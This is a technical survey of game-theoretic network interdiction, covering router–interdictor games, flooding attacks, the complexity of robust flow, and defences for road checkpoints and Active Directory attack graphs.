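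Lin and colleagues prove a related result for their game between an intruder and a defender who places sensors. If the intruder uses at most one route at a time, the intruder's equilibrium payoff is the lowest that any defence can impose. Committing to a strategy in advance therefore cannot lower it, and the defender's best commitment may even raise it.

### What defensive spending buys

When both players have ample funds and p2 is above 1, a larger network carries more but leaves both payoffs at zero. The extra deliveries earn just enough to cover the extra transport cost, so an operator that judged the investment by deliveries would mistake it for a success.

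This changes if the interdictor's budget is limited. Suppose it can spend at most 2 on an attack, which is just enough to hold the router's payoff to zero in the original network. If all capacities double, blocking b→t costs 4, and the interdictor can afford to block only a→t or a→b. The router can then safely send 4 units along s-b-t and earn 8. If capacities triple instead, no attack is possible because even the smallest links cost 3 to block, and the router earns 18 on a maximum flow of 9 units. These payoffs do not include the cost of the expansion. Extra capacity protects the network here only because the model assumes that the cost of attacking a link is proportional to its capacity.

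The other option is to make attacks more expensive without adding capacity. Against an interdictor with ample funds, a uniform increase in the cost of attacking helps the router only if it ends the attacks. In the example, the cost per unit of capacity has to rise from 1 to just over 2. The router could pay up to 6 per play for that increase, but a smaller uniform increase is worth nothing.

To send the cheapest maximum flow safely, the router only needs each link's attack cost to exceed p2 times the flow on that link, so it doesn't have to protect every link equally.

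| Link | Flow | Attack cost needed | Current attack cost | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 1 | Over 2 | 3 | None |
| s→b | 2 | Over 4 | 3 | Just over 1 |
| a→b | 0 | None | 1 | None |
| a→t | 1 | Over 2 | 1 | Just over 1 |
| b→t | 2 | Over 4 | 2 | Just over 2 |

The increases add up to a little over 4, whereas doubling the attack cost of every link would add 10. If the router knows that the interdictor cannot spend more than 2 on an attack, even smaller increases are enough. Raising the attack costs of a→t and b→t to just over 2 adds little more than 1 in total and makes both links too expensive for the interdictor to attack.

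These calculations assume that the router knows p2 or the interdictor's budget. They also assume that the interdictor weighs damage against cost, that the router cannot redirect flow around a blocked link, and that the cheapest maximum flow uses only the cheapest paths. The assumption about the interdictor's motives matters most for deterrence. An attacker who wants to cause damage at almost any price has a very high p2, so moderate increases in attack costs will not discourage it, although they can still put links beyond its budget. An operator can also waste money by misjudging p2, for example by raising the attack cost to 1.9 per unit because it believes p2 is 1.8 when the true value is 2.

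### An attacker of unknown strength

How much is it worth to know an attacker's budget? Grimsman, Hespanha and Marden (2020), in *Stackelberg Equilibria for Two-Player Network Routing Games on Parallel Networks*, answer this question for a different kind of attack. The router is again the defender, but the attacker floods links with junk traffic instead of blocking them outright. If a link of capacity c carries f units of legitimate traffic and g units of junk, the amount of legitimate traffic lost is

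f + g − c,

or zero if this is negative.

The router must send a fixed amount r over parallel links from s to t, and it reveals its route before the attacker moves. The attacker can send up to A units of junk. Sending traffic carries no penalty for either side, so A is purely a budget. The router tries to minimise the lost traffic, and the attacker to maximise it.

In their main example, two links have capacities 3 and 6, and the router sends 5 units. An attacker with a strength of 2 or less can do no harm if the router puts 1 unit on the small link and 4 on the large one, which leaves 2 units of spare capacity on each. When A is between 3 and 6, the attacker has two good options. It can fill the small link with junk and stop everything the router sends there, or put all its junk on the large link. The router's best response is to make the two losses equal. If f1 is the legitimate traffic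 on the small link, this requires

f1 = (5 − f1) + A − 6,

so f1 is (A − 1)/2. A stronger attacker is a greater threat to the large link, so the router moves traffic to the small one.

A router that knows only that A lies between 4 and 7 has to compromise. Grimsman and colleagues judge a route by its worst shortfall, the greatest extra loss compared with the best route for the true value of A. They define the value of information as the smallest worst shortfall any route can achieve. In the example, the best compromise sends 2 units on the small link and 3 on the large one.

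| Attack strength A | Best route if A is known (small link, large link) | Traffic lost on that route | Traffic lost on the compromise route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.5, 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

The worst shortfall is 0.5, so knowing A exactly is worth at most half a unit of traffic.

For two links with capacities c1 and c2, where c1 is the smaller, the value of information is a quarter of the length of the overlap between the router's interval for A and the interval from c1 to c2. Here the overlap runs from 4 to 6, and a quarter of its length is 0.5. If the intervals do not overlap, the value is zero. (The printed theorem has these two cases the wrong way round, but the proof and the example agree with the version given here.)

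The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. Each additional unit of attack strength moves the best f1 by half a unit, and the compromise lies midway between the best choices for the two ends of the overlap. The formula also needs a condition on r that the theorem omits. If r is between c2 − c1 and 2c1 (3 and 6 in this example), the route that equalises the losses always fits within the capacities.

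If the router knows that A is below c1 or above c2, more precise information doesn't help, because one route is best across the whole range. Information also doesn't help if the two links have the same capacity. A router that knows nothing about A has a shortfall of at most (c2 − c1)/4, or 0.75 units here. The value of information therefore depends on the difference between the two links' capacities, not on their sum, which is the capacity of the minimum cut.

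Grimsman and colleagues also determine when a fixed route and a fixed attack can form an equilibrium. In the two-link example, this is possible only if A is at most 2, when the attacker can do no harm, or at least 6.5, when the router cannot avoid losing A − 4 units. If A is between 2 and 6.5, at least one player would want to change their choice after seeing the other's.

Revealing the route does not hurt the router. An attacker with a strength of 4 can toss a coin, putting 3 units of junk on the small link and 1 on the large one if it lands heads, and all 4 on the large link if it lands tails. The router then loses 1.5 units on average whatever its route, the same as when it reveals its best route. Secrecy would gain the router nothing because it can divide its traffic between the links instead of choosing between them at random. An evader who has to take a single path cannot do this, so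 it needs to keep the path secret.

Flooding attacks also weaken the connection with minimum cuts, because the best attack can include links outside the minimum cut. In another example from Grimsman and colleagues, traffic crosses two parallel links with capacities 2 and 4, which form the minimum cut, and then eight parallel links with capacity 1 each. The router sends 2 units, divided equally at each stage, and the attacker has a strength of 5. Attacking only the first stage stops 1 unit, and attacking only the second stops 1.25. Attacking both stops 1.375 units. The attacker fills the first link with 2 units of junk, which stops 1 unit of traffic, and uses the other 3 to fill three of the eight later links, which stops another 0.375. Even on parallel links, finding the best attack on a known route is NP-hard.

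A router that faces repeated attacks can try to learn how the attacker responds. *Adaptive learning in two-player Stackelberg games with application to network security* (Yang, Poovendran and Hespanha, 2021) develops a method for this and illustrates it with a simulated flooding attack. The router assumes that the attacker's response follows a formula with some unknown parameters. It keeps adjusting its estimates of these parameters to reduce the difference between the attacks and losses it observes and those the formula predicts. Meanwhile, it gradually changes its route to lower the predicted loss.

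Yang and colleagues prove that the predictions become accurate to within any chosen margin in finite time, provided the formula can describe the attacker's true behaviour. If it cannot, the margin has to be larger than the mismatch. The parameter estimates may be wrong even when the predictions are accurate, because several sets of parameters may fit the attacks the router has seen. The router can identify the right set only if its actions vary enough to reveal the differences. The method also looks only for small improvements, so it may settle on a route that is better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. It treats the attacker's response as a fixed rule, so it does not account for an attacker who holds back at first to mislead the router.

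## A fixed number of attacks or checkpoints

A budget can also limit the number of links attacked. A saboteur with k crews can disable k links at once, whatever their capacities, and a police force with k patrols can run k checkpoints. Attacking a link then costs nothing, but no attack can include more than k links. If k is 1, the max-flow min-cut theorem still gives the equilibrium payoffs. If k is any fixed number above 1 and the goods stopped at a blocked link are lost, computing the payoffs is NP-hard, as Matuschke (2025) proved in *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction*. The question had been open since 2017, when two researchers found an error in an earlier proof.

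### The robust flow problem

The router, here the defender, chooses a path flow within the capacities, and transport is free. The interdictor then removes k links. The robust flow problem is to find the flow that leaves the most after the worst removal, which means maximising

(total flow) − (largest amount that any k links can stop).

In the randomised counterpart, the interdictor moves first and chooses a probability for each set of k links. The router then picks a flow, knowing the probabilities but not which set will be drawn. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) uses a minimax theorem to show that the two problems have the same value, so randomising helps the interdictor as much as seeing the router's flow in advance. As in the routing game, the router does not need to randomise.

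Both problems can be written as a pair of linear programs. The router's program has a variable for each path and one for the worst loss. Its constraints are that the flow on each link is at most the link's capacity, and that the flow due to cross each set S of k links is at most the worst loss. The dual has a variable y(e) for each link e and a probability z(S) for each set S. It minimises the sum of c(e)y(e), where c(e) is the capacity of link e. For every path, the sum of y(e) over its links plus the probability of stopping the path must be at least 1.

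A minimum cut still solves the problem if every link has capacity 1. Disser and Matuschke (2017) prove in *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow* that any maximum flow is a maximum robust flow in this case. If a minimum cut has m links and m is greater than k, the interdictor can remove k of them and leave at most m − k units of flow. A maximum flow still delivers at least m − k units after any k links are removed, because each link carries at most 1 unit.

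The strategies from the hidden-route game with perfect detection also extend to k checkpoints. The inspector picks k of the m links in a smallest cut at random, which raises the probability of detection from 1/m to k/m. The analysis is harder when some links carry more than others or some targets matter more.

### One link

If the interdictor can remove only one link, the worst loss is the largest amount on any link. Suppose the router keeps this amount at or below some level θ. It can then send as much as a minimum cut allows when no link counts for more than θ, and it loses at most θ. The value of the game is the largest result, over all θ, of

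(minimum cut with capacities min(c(e), θ)) − θ.

In the five-link network, a level of 1 lets 2 units through and puts 1 at risk, while a level of 2 lets 3 units through and puts 2 at risk. Either way 1 unit survives, and the interdictor can prevent the router from getting more than that through by always removing b→t.

Aneja, Chandrasekaran and Nair showed in 2001 that a linear program finds the best θ in polynomial time. The resulting flow also has the largest possible total, so protecting against an attack doesn't reduce the flow when no attack occurs. They also found an efficient way to compute the best flow in whole units, although less of that flow may remain after an attack than with the best fractional flow.

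In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Network Security Vulnerability Assessment and Mitigation*, Gueye and Marbukh (2012) study a game between a router and an interdictor. The router must move a fixed amount of flow D and tries to lose as little of it as possible. The interdictor either attacks one link e, gaining the flow on e minus a cost μ(e), or does not attack.

The max-flow min-cut theorem gives the interdictor's equilibrium payoff directly. To hold every attack's net gain to θ, the router must keep the average flow on each link e within both c(e) and μ(e) + θ. A flow of D within these limits exists only if every cut has room for it. For any part F of a cut, this requires

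(capacity of the cut's other links) + (attack costs in F) + θ × (number of links in F) ≥ D.

The smallest θ that satisfies all these conditions is therefore the largest value of

(D − capacity of the cut's other links − attack costs in F) / (number of links in F),

over all cuts and all nonempty parts F of them. If this is negative, every attack loses money and the interdictor stays away. Otherwise, the interdictor can choose at random, with equal probabilities, among the links of the best F. Gueye and Marbukh derive the formula from the theory of blocking polyhedra, and their version also covers several origins and destinations with fixed supplies and demands.

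The best target may be only part of a cut. Suppose the router must move 3 units through the five-link network and attacks are free. Targeting the whole minimum cut gives the interdictor a payoff of 3/2, but targeting b→t alone gives (3 − 1)/1 = 2, because a→t can carry only 1 of the 3 units. If the router fortifies b→t so that attacking it costs 1.5, the payoff falls only to 1.5, because the interdictor switches to attacking s→a or s→b with equal probability.

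Spreading goods over more routes lowers the loss but may raise transport costs. Gueye and Marbukh therefore limit the router to flows that cost at most b and solve the game for each b. They have no general formula for this version and use Gambit, a program for solving games. In an example with 4 units to move, the interdictor's payoff fell quickly as b rose and then levelled off, so a fairly small selection of flows gave almost all the protection available.

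### Why two links are different

The next network follows an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, with numbers filled in. Twelve links of capacity 1 and one link of capacity 18 run from s to a node v. Three links, each of capacity 30, run from v to t. The only minimum cut is the set of thirteen links out of s, with capacity 30. The interdictor can remove two links.

| Version of the game | Links the interdictor removes | Units that arrive |
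|---|---|---|
| The router sees the removal, then sends | The large link and one small link | 11 |
| Random removal, goods can switch links | Two final links, at random | 10 |
| Random removal, stopped goods are lost | The large link and one final link, at random | 8 |

In the second version, the router reserves an amount on each link in advance. After the interdictor removes links, the goods can take any open route within the reserved amounts. The router can send 30 units and reserve 10 on each final link. If the interdictor removes two final links, 10 units arrive. If it removes the large link and a final link, the 12 units from the small links still arrive through the other two final links.

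In the third version, goods cannot change course. Suppose the router sends the same 30 units and spreads the goods from each first link evenly over the three final links. Removing the large link and a final link now stops 18 units and a third of the other 12, which leaves 8. The router cannot do better, because each of the 12 units on the small links gets through the interdictor's random plan with probability 2/3.

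The second and third versions differ only if k is at least 2, because removing one link from a flow without loops reduces the flow by exactly the amount on that link, whether or not the rest can be rerouted.

To see where the minimum cut loses its role, suppose the interdictor may remove two links on average instead of at most two each time. It could remove all three final links half the time and only the large link the other half. Goods on the large link would never arrive, and goods on the small links would arrive half the time, so only 6 units would get through on average. This plan removes each of the four links with probability 1/2 and never removes two links on the same path at once.

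The interdictor cannot carry out this plan if each attack is limited to two links. The four probabilities add up to 2, so each attack would have to contain exactly two of the four links. Any attack that removed the large link would also remove a final link, and the second removal would be wasted on goods that had to cross both links.

A limit on the average works like a charge of θ for each link removed. The interdictor can then judge each link of a cut separately: it removes the link if the flow there exceeds θ and leaves it alone otherwise. The value is again a matter of minimum cuts, namely the largest result, over all θ, of

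(minimum cut with capacities min(c(e), θ)) − kθ.

In the example, the best θ is 6. The links out of s then have a total capacity of 18, as do the final links, and 18 − 2 × 6 = 6. Matuschke therefore describes the routing game with attack costs as a Lagrangian relaxation of the robust flow problem, in which a charge for each attack replaces the limit on the number of attacks.

When each attack is limited to k links, whether a link belongs in an attack depends on which other links the attack contains. Knowing the probability of attack for each link separately was enough in the routing game, but here it does not determine what the interdictor can achieve, so the dual program must include a probability for every set of k links.

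*Rerouting flows when links fail* (Matuschke, McCormick and Oriolo, 2017) studies a stricter form of rerouting. After any one link fails, the router must be able to redirect all the interrupted goods from the point of failure without disturbing the rest. This weakens the relation between flows and cuts, but the capacity of a suitably redefined minimum cut is still at most twice the largest flow that meets this requirement. Finding that flow is NP-hard even if every capacity is 1 or 2.

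### What the interdictor gains by randomising

If the router can see which links the interdictor removes, the interdictor has to destroy capacity, because the router will use whatever remains. If the interdictor chooses at random and the router can't see the choice, it can instead target links that the router needs but could easily replace if it knew which ones would fail. Suppose 1,000 links of capacity 1 lead from s to v, and ten very large links lead from v to t. If the router can see the interdictor's nine removals, the interdictor does best to cut nine small links, and 991 units arrive. If the interdictor removes nine of the ten large links at random and the router doesn't know which, only 100 units arrive on average.

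Bertsimas and colleagues prove that at most k + 1 times as much arrives after the best visible removal as under the best random plan, whether or not goods can switch links. They also show that, against random removals, letting goods switch links multiplies the amount that arrives by at most k. Neither bound can be improved. In the example with 1,000 small links, the ratio is 9.91 and the bound is 10.

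The formula for an average limit gives a quick estimate of all these values. It never exceeds the amount that arrives when stopped goods are lost, and that amount is at most

1 + ⌊k/2⌋⌈k/2⌉/(k + 1)

times the estimate, where the two brackets round k/2 down and up. For k = 2 the factor is 4/3, which the network with thirteen links out of s reaches exactly, since 8 is 4/3 of 6. For k = 10 it is about 3.3, so the estimate becomes less useful as the number of attacks grows.

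### A wrong proof and a correct result

In 2007, Du and Chandrasekaran published a proof that the robust flow problem is NP-hard when each attack hits two links. They studied how to check a proposed solution of the dual program, which requires finding the path with the smallest sum of link prices and probability of being stopped. If each attack hits one link, the probabilities add up along the path, so the check is a shortest-path problem. If each attack hits two, an attack on two links of the same path counts only once, and Du and Chandrasekaran showed that the check is NP-hard. They then relied on a theorem that checking solutions and optimising over them are equally hard.

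Disser and Matuschke point out that this theorem is about optimising arbitrary linear objectives, whereas the robust flow problem has a special objective that gives the attack probabilities zero weight. Every network in the 2007 proof also has a cut of two links. An interdictor who removes both links stops all flow, so the answer is always zero and trivial to find. *Computational Methods for Path-based Robust Flows* (2017) makes the same criticism of the objective. Bertsimas and colleagues had meanwhile relied on the 2007 proof for their own statement about fixed k.

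Disser and Matuschke replaced the faulty proof with a proof that the problem is NP-hard if k can grow with the network. The new proof relies on the difficulty of finding the k links that stop the most flow. For a fixed k, the interdictor can try every set of k links, so this approach could not settle the case of two links. They did settle that case for flows in whole units, showing that it is NP-hard even to tell a robust value of 2 from a value of 3.

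Matuschke resolved the fractional case by turning a colouring problem into a flow problem. A colour class is a set of nodes in a graph, no two of which are neighbours. A fractional colouring gives weights to colour classes so that the weights of the classes containing each node add up to 1. Deciding whether a graph has a fractional colouring of total weight at most ℓ is NP-complete.

The proof starts with an interdictor who may remove one link or certain pairs of links. The network is a chain of stages, one for each edge of the graph. Each stage has ℓ parallel links of capacity 1, and two of them are labelled with the edge's end nodes, one node each. The interdictor may remove two links only if they have the same label.

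Suppose the router has to send ℓ units, which fills every link, and may never lose more than 1 unit. Each full link carries 1 unit, so removing two of them loses only 1 unit in total only if the same goods cross both. All the goods on one link with label v must therefore cross every link with label v. Neighbouring vertices label parallel links in one of the stages, so no path can include both labels. The labels on each path therefore form a colour class, unless the path has no labels, and a suitable flow exists exactly when the graph has a fractional colouring of weight at most ℓ.

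The rest of the proof removes the restriction on pairs. Matuschke adds goods that must cross both links of each forbidden pair, so an interdictor who removed both would waste part of the attack. The construction leaves k unchanged and also works for whole units.

| Version | k = 1 | Fixed k above 1 | k grows with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sees the removal first | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
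| Random removal, goods can switch links | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Random removal, stopped goods are lost | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

So the 2007 conclusion was right, although its proof was not. The problem in the first row is easy for fixed k because the interdictor can compute a maximum flow for each set of k links it could remove. With 30 links and k = 2, there are only 435 pairs to try. Allowing random plans makes the problem harder here, although it usually makes such problems easier because averages of plans are also plans.

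If k can grow, Matuschke's result is stronger than NP-hardness. It implies that no mixed-integer program of reasonable size can describe the problem in general, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. Nobody knows how well fast methods can approximate the answer. The guarantees of all known fast methods get worse in proportion to k, but better guarantees have not been ruled out.

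### Checkpoints on Mumbai's roads

Since the terrorist attacks of 2008, the Mumbai police have inspected vehicles at a limited number of road checkpoints. In the game, the router is the attacker, who picks a path to a target, and the interdictor is the police. Targets differ in importance, so spreading the checkpoints evenly over a smallest cut is no longer enough. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* reports that the city's road network has 9,503 nodes and 20,416 links. There are more than 10^36 ways to place ten checkpoints on it.

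Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*, replaced this game with a much smaller approximate one that a linear program can solve. In the smaller game, they optimised the probability of a checkpoint on each link without accounting for how checkpoints combine. They then gave two procedures for turning these probabilities into actual placements and proved that both procedures work under certain assumptions. They tested the method on part of the Mumbai network.

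Calculating with the removal probability of each link, while ignoring combinations of removals, can overstate what the police will achieve. In the example with thirteen links out of s, this method implies that police who can remove two links can hold deliveries to 6 units, but the true figure is 8.

Jain and colleagues solve the original game exactly with an algorithm called SNARES. Like related methods, it starts with a short list of strategies for each player and solves the game restricted to those lists. It then looks for a strategy outside the lists that would do better for either player, adds it and solves again. When neither player can do better with a strategy outside the lists, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game, even though the lists contain only a tiny share of all strategies.

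SNARES builds its first lists from a minimum cut, a reasonable starting point for the search. To save time, it also accepts replies that improve on the current ones even if they are not the best, and finds good checkpoint placements by adding one checkpoint at a time. Jain and colleagues report that earlier exact methods could handle only the southern tip of Mumbai, while SNARES found an optimal strategy for the city's entire road network. A computer can therefore solve a game of this size despite its worst-case difficulty, but the test did not measure how often real checkpoints stop an attack.

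### Blocking links in attack graphs

Inside an organisation's computer system, the links are access rights. Microsoft's Active Directory manages accounts and permissions on Windows networks. In its attack graph, the nodes are computers, accounts and security groups, and a link from one node to another means that an intruder who controls the first can take over the second. The intruder typically starts from an ordinary account and tries to reach the domain administrator, who controls everything. Both intruders and defenders use a free tool called BloodHound to find the shortest such route.

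In *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022) let the defender block a fixed number of links by revoking access rights. Some links cannot be blocked because the organisation needs them. Each remaining step has a chance of failure, and the intruder picks the entry point and route with the highest chance of success. Finding the best links to block is NP-hard even if all routes are short, whether the defender uses a fixed plan or a random one.

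Real attack graphs, however, are mostly tree-shaped, like an organisation chart, so most nodes have only one useful outgoing link. Guo and colleagues compress each chain of such nodes into a single step and consider blocking only the blockable link nearest the chain's end. The resulting integer program is small enough for standard software to solve.

The tests used three synthetic graphs, because organisations keep their real ones secret. R2000 has 5,997 nodes and 18,795 links, R4000 has 12,001 nodes and 45,780 links, and ADS10 has 3,015 nodes and 12,775 links. Each test had 20 entry points far from the administrator. The table gives the intruder's chance of success in per cent, averaged over ten random draws of entry points and blockable links. The greedy method blocks one link at a time, always choosing the one that helps the defender most at that step.

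| Graph | Links blocked | Greedy | Best fixed plan | Best random plan found | Lower bound for random plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2000 | 5 | 52.1 | 48.0 | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| R4000 | 5 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| ADS10 | 5 | 44.8 | 40.9 | 30.0 | 29.7 |
| R2000 | 10 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| R4000 | 10 | 37.6 | 11.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| ADS10 | 10 | 44.8 | 31.5 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Randomising the blocks more than halves the intruder's chances of success on R4000 with five blocks. It doesn't help on R2000 with ten, where the best fixed plan already matches the lower bound. On two of the graphs, doubling the number of blocks doesn't improve the greedy method's result. Blocking one link is useless if an equally good route remains, so a method that judges links one at a time finds no improvement.

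On a desktop computer, the integer program found the best fixed plan within 0.1 seconds in every setting. The methods for random plans took less than 12 seconds. An exact method based on how closely the graph resembles a tree finished in only three of the six settings, and took more than four hours in one of them.

Guo and colleagues calculate the figures for random plans by multiplying the chances of passing each link, as if the defender blocked links independently. The lower bound therefore applies only to plans evaluated this way. A defender who coordinates the blocks, like the one who tossed a coin to place a single sensor, might do better.

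Guo and colleagues also used minimum cuts to narrow the choice of links to block. They trained a program to choose the links by trial and error, but on large graphs it had too many decisions to make. They therefore gave it a shortlist that starts with the blockable links of a minimum cut and, if there is room, adds those closest to the administrator. With ten blocks and a shortlist of 15 links on ADS10, the program found the best fixed plan in nine of ten trials, after four hours of training.

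In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the intruder commits to one route. Their intruder tries one step at a time. A step can succeed, fail or lead to detection, which ends the attack. After a failure, the intruder can continue from any node it already controls. The best next step depends on which steps have succeeded, which have failed and which are untried, so a graph with 100 compressed steps has up to 3^100 situations to consider.

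Goel and colleagues train a neural network to estimate an intruder's chance of success against a given plan for blocking links. A second program keeps a varied collection of plans and improves them through small random changes, using the network's estimates as a guide. Training alternates with this search, so the network learns from new plans and the plans adapt to a better-trained intruder. On the smallest of three synthetic graphs, the result was within 0.1 per cent of the optimum. On the two larger graphs, it beat the methods they compared it with.

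## Games in which the defender protects nodes

Defenders often guard nodes, such as airports, pumping stations and servers, instead of choosing routes or inspecting links. The max-flow min-cut theorem can still apply to these games. If each node is split into an entry and an exit joined by a new link, checking the node means checking that link. When no link runs straight from s to t, an inspector who can watch one intermediate node catches a hidden traveller with probability 1/k, where k is now the smallest number of nodes that separate s from t.

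That game and the routing game are tractable because their payoffs are sums over paths, which lets a flow and a cut bound each other. The payoffs in the three models below are not such sums. Sets of nodes whose removal disconnects the network still determine where attackers strike and what defenders guard, but the payoff is generally not the capacity of a minimum cut.

### When the larger force wins

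*The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) studies an attacker who wants to break a network apart. The game has no origin or destination. A cut set here is a set of nodes whose removal disconnects the rest of the network, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it does the same.

Both players assign force to nodes at the same time. The player who assigns more force to a node wins it, and the defender wins ties. The attacker succeeds by winning every node of at least one minimal cut set. Success is worth vA to the attacker, and an intact network is worth vD to the defender. Each unit of force reduces the payoff of the player who assigns it by 1, whether or not that player wins the node.

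Suppose that node 1 links to nodes 2 and 3, both of these link to node 4, and node 4 links to node 5. The minimal cut sets are {2, 3} and {4}. The defender has to save both cut sets, but can save {2, 3} by holding either of its nodes. The attacker needs to capture only one cut set.

The main theorem covers networks whose minimal cut sets have no nodes in common. Let S be the sum of 1/n over all minimal cut sets, where n is the number of nodes in the set. In every equilibrium, the payoffs are

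attacker: vA − vD/S, or zero if this is negative

defender: vD − S × vA, or zero if this is negative.

In the example, S is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5. If vA is 4 and vD is 12, the attacker gets zero and the defender gets 6. If vA is still 4 but vD is 3, the defender gets zero and the attacker gets 2.

When vD is 12, the defender can draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, put a force of 4u on node 4, and toss a coin to decide whether node 2 or node 3 gets a force of 2u. The attacker does nothing with probability 1/2. With probability 1/3 it attacks node 4, with a force drawn uniformly between 0 and 4. With probability 1/6 it attacks nodes 2 and 3 with equal forces, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Kovenock and Roberson's published formula for the defender's joint distribution gives some events a negative probability in networks like this one. The defender's strategy described here has the same distribution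 of force at each node as their formula.

Each of these attacks breaks even. A force of 2 on node 4 costs 2 and wins half the time, which is worth 2. A force of 1 on each of nodes 2 and 3 has the same total cost and the same chance of winning. Launching both attacks together would cost 4 and still win only half the time, because the defender's forces are strong or weak at the same time, so the attacker attacks at most one cut set. The defender gains nothing by guarding both node 2 and node 3, because the attacker puts equal force on the two and only the stronger guard matters.

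This pattern holds in every equilibrium. Like the routing game, this game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, so every equilibrium attack must be a best reply to the defence above. Attacking two cut sets is not a best reply, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium. The same reasoning limits the defender to one node in each cut set.

Adding a node 6 that links only to node 5 makes node 5 a third minimal cut set, which raises S to 2.5 and lowers the defender's payoff from 6 to 2. The smallest cut set contains one node both before and after the change, so its size cannot determine the payoff. The defender has to be ready at every cut set at once, and the costs of doing so add up. The nodes also have no fixed capacities or attack costs to sum over a cut, because the force needed to take a node depends on how much the defender has put there. Kovenock and Roberson solve only particular networks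 when minimal cut sets overlap.

The single attack also depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. Kovenock and Roberson cite a 2007 result by Clark and Konrad for networks in which every minimal cut set is a single node. The attacker attacks all of these nodes if a player's chance of winning a node equals its share of the total force there. In an experiment that Kovenock and Roberson ran with Sheremeta, attackers attacked a single node more than 80 per cent of the time when the larger force always won. Under the share rule, they attacked every node less than 30 per cent of the time and a single node almost 45 per cent of the time, so the theory predicted behaviour much better under the larger-force rule.

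### When large connected parts are worth more

In *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017), the defender moves first and pays cD for each node it protects. The attacker sees which nodes are protected, then pays cA for each node it attacks. An attack removes a node if and only if the node is unprotected.

Each connected component of the surviving network is worth f(x), where x is its number of nodes, f(0) is zero and each additional node adds more than the one before. If f(x) is x², for example, a connected network of ten nodes is worth 100, but two separate components of five nodes are worth 50 in total. The defender's payoff is the total value of the surviving components minus the cost of protection. The attacker's payoff is the negative of that total value, minus the cost of the attack.

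A separator is a set of nodes whose removal increases the number of connected parts. It is essential if removing only some of its nodes would create fewer parts. Dziubiński and Goyal prove that a best attack has up to two components: an essential separator that would be worth attacking on its own, and further nodes whose removal only makes the parts smaller. The defender protects either every node or a minimal transversal, a set that includes at least one node from each separator it is meant to block and no superfluous nodes.

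The example is a star with a centre and three outer nodes, where f(x) = x². The table shows the ranges of cD for which the defender chooses each level of protection.

| Attack cost cA | Protect all four | Protect the centre only | Protect nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | cD below 4 | Never | cD above 4; all nodes lost |
| 1 to 5 | cD below 3.25 | Never | cD above 3.25; centre lost |
| 5 to 7 | cD below 2.33 | cD from 2.33 to 6; one outer node lost | cD above 6; centre lost |
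| 7 to 13 | Never | cD below 13; nothing lost | cD above 13; centre lost |
| Above 13 | Never | Never | Always; nothing lost |

On every network, apart from ties between equally good choices, the defender never protects more nodes as protection becomes more expensive, and its payoff never rises. A higher attack cost can lead the defender to protect either more nodes or fewer. For example, when cD is 3.5, the defender protects all four nodes if cA is below 1, none if it is between 1 and 5, only the centre if it is between 5 and 13, and none if it is above 13. Between 1 and 5, protecting only the centre is not worth its cost because the attacker would still remove outer nodes.

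Extra links can harm the defender. In an example with 12 nodes, where cD is 50 and cA is between 23 and 31, the defender protects one node and lets the attacker remove another. The surviving network is worth 101, so the defender gets 51. With one more link, removing that other node would no longer split the network. If the defender still protected only one node, the attacker would remove two and leave a network worth 82. The defender's best response is to protect two nodes and keep the whole network, worth 144, but its payoff falls to 44.

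The size of the smallest separator still affects whether the attacker is deterred. Suppose a network has ten nodes, f(x) is x², and cA is 20, which makes it unprofitable to remove nodes without splitting the network. Removing k nodes leaves 10 − k nodes worth at least 1 each, so it destroys at most 90 + k in value, at a cost of 20k. Such an attack can be profitable only if k is at most 4. If every separator has at least five nodes, the network is therefore safe without any protection.

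Beyond such bounds, max-flow min-cut duality does not give the payoff, because the value of each part of the network depends on its size. The damage from removing one node depends on which others the attacker removes. A smallest separator may cut off a single outer node, while a slightly larger one splits the network in half. Balanced separators, unlike smallest ones, are hard to find, and *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) uses this difficulty to prove a related problem NP-complete: deciding whether one attack of a given size can achieve a given payoff against every defence of a given size.

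Dziubiński and Goyal also consider nodes that decide separately whether to protect themselves. The survivors in each connected part share its value equally. In the star with cA = 10 and cD = 5, a single defender would protect the centre and get 16 − 5 = 11. The centre's own share of the intact network is 4, which is less than cD, so it does not protect itself. The attacker removes it, leaving the three outer nodes with a total of 3.

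### When each node defends itself

In *Attack and interception in networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023) study separate defenders who face an attacker travelling through the network. One of their examples is the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. They say the bomb entered the airline system in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London. In the terms used earlier, the attacker is the router and each node is an interdictor.

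The attacker starts at node 0 and chooses a target and a path to it. At the same time, each node i chooses the probability x(i) of stopping an attack that reaches it, at a cost of x(i)²/2. An attack succeeds if it gets past every node on the path, including the target. The attacker then gains the target's value, b(i), and the target loses the same amount. Nodes that the attacker only passes through lose nothing, so a node that is never a target does not guard itself.

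The main theorem states that there is exactly one equilibrium if all targets have different values, apart from the choice between equally good paths. The attacker usually randomises over several targets. Each target then guards itself just enough to make the attacker indifferent between them. If U is the attacker's expected payoff, a target that the attacker can reach without passing another target chooses

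x(i) = 1 − U/b(i).

If the attacker has to pass other targets, and k is the last of them before i, then

x(i) = 1 − b(k)/b(i).

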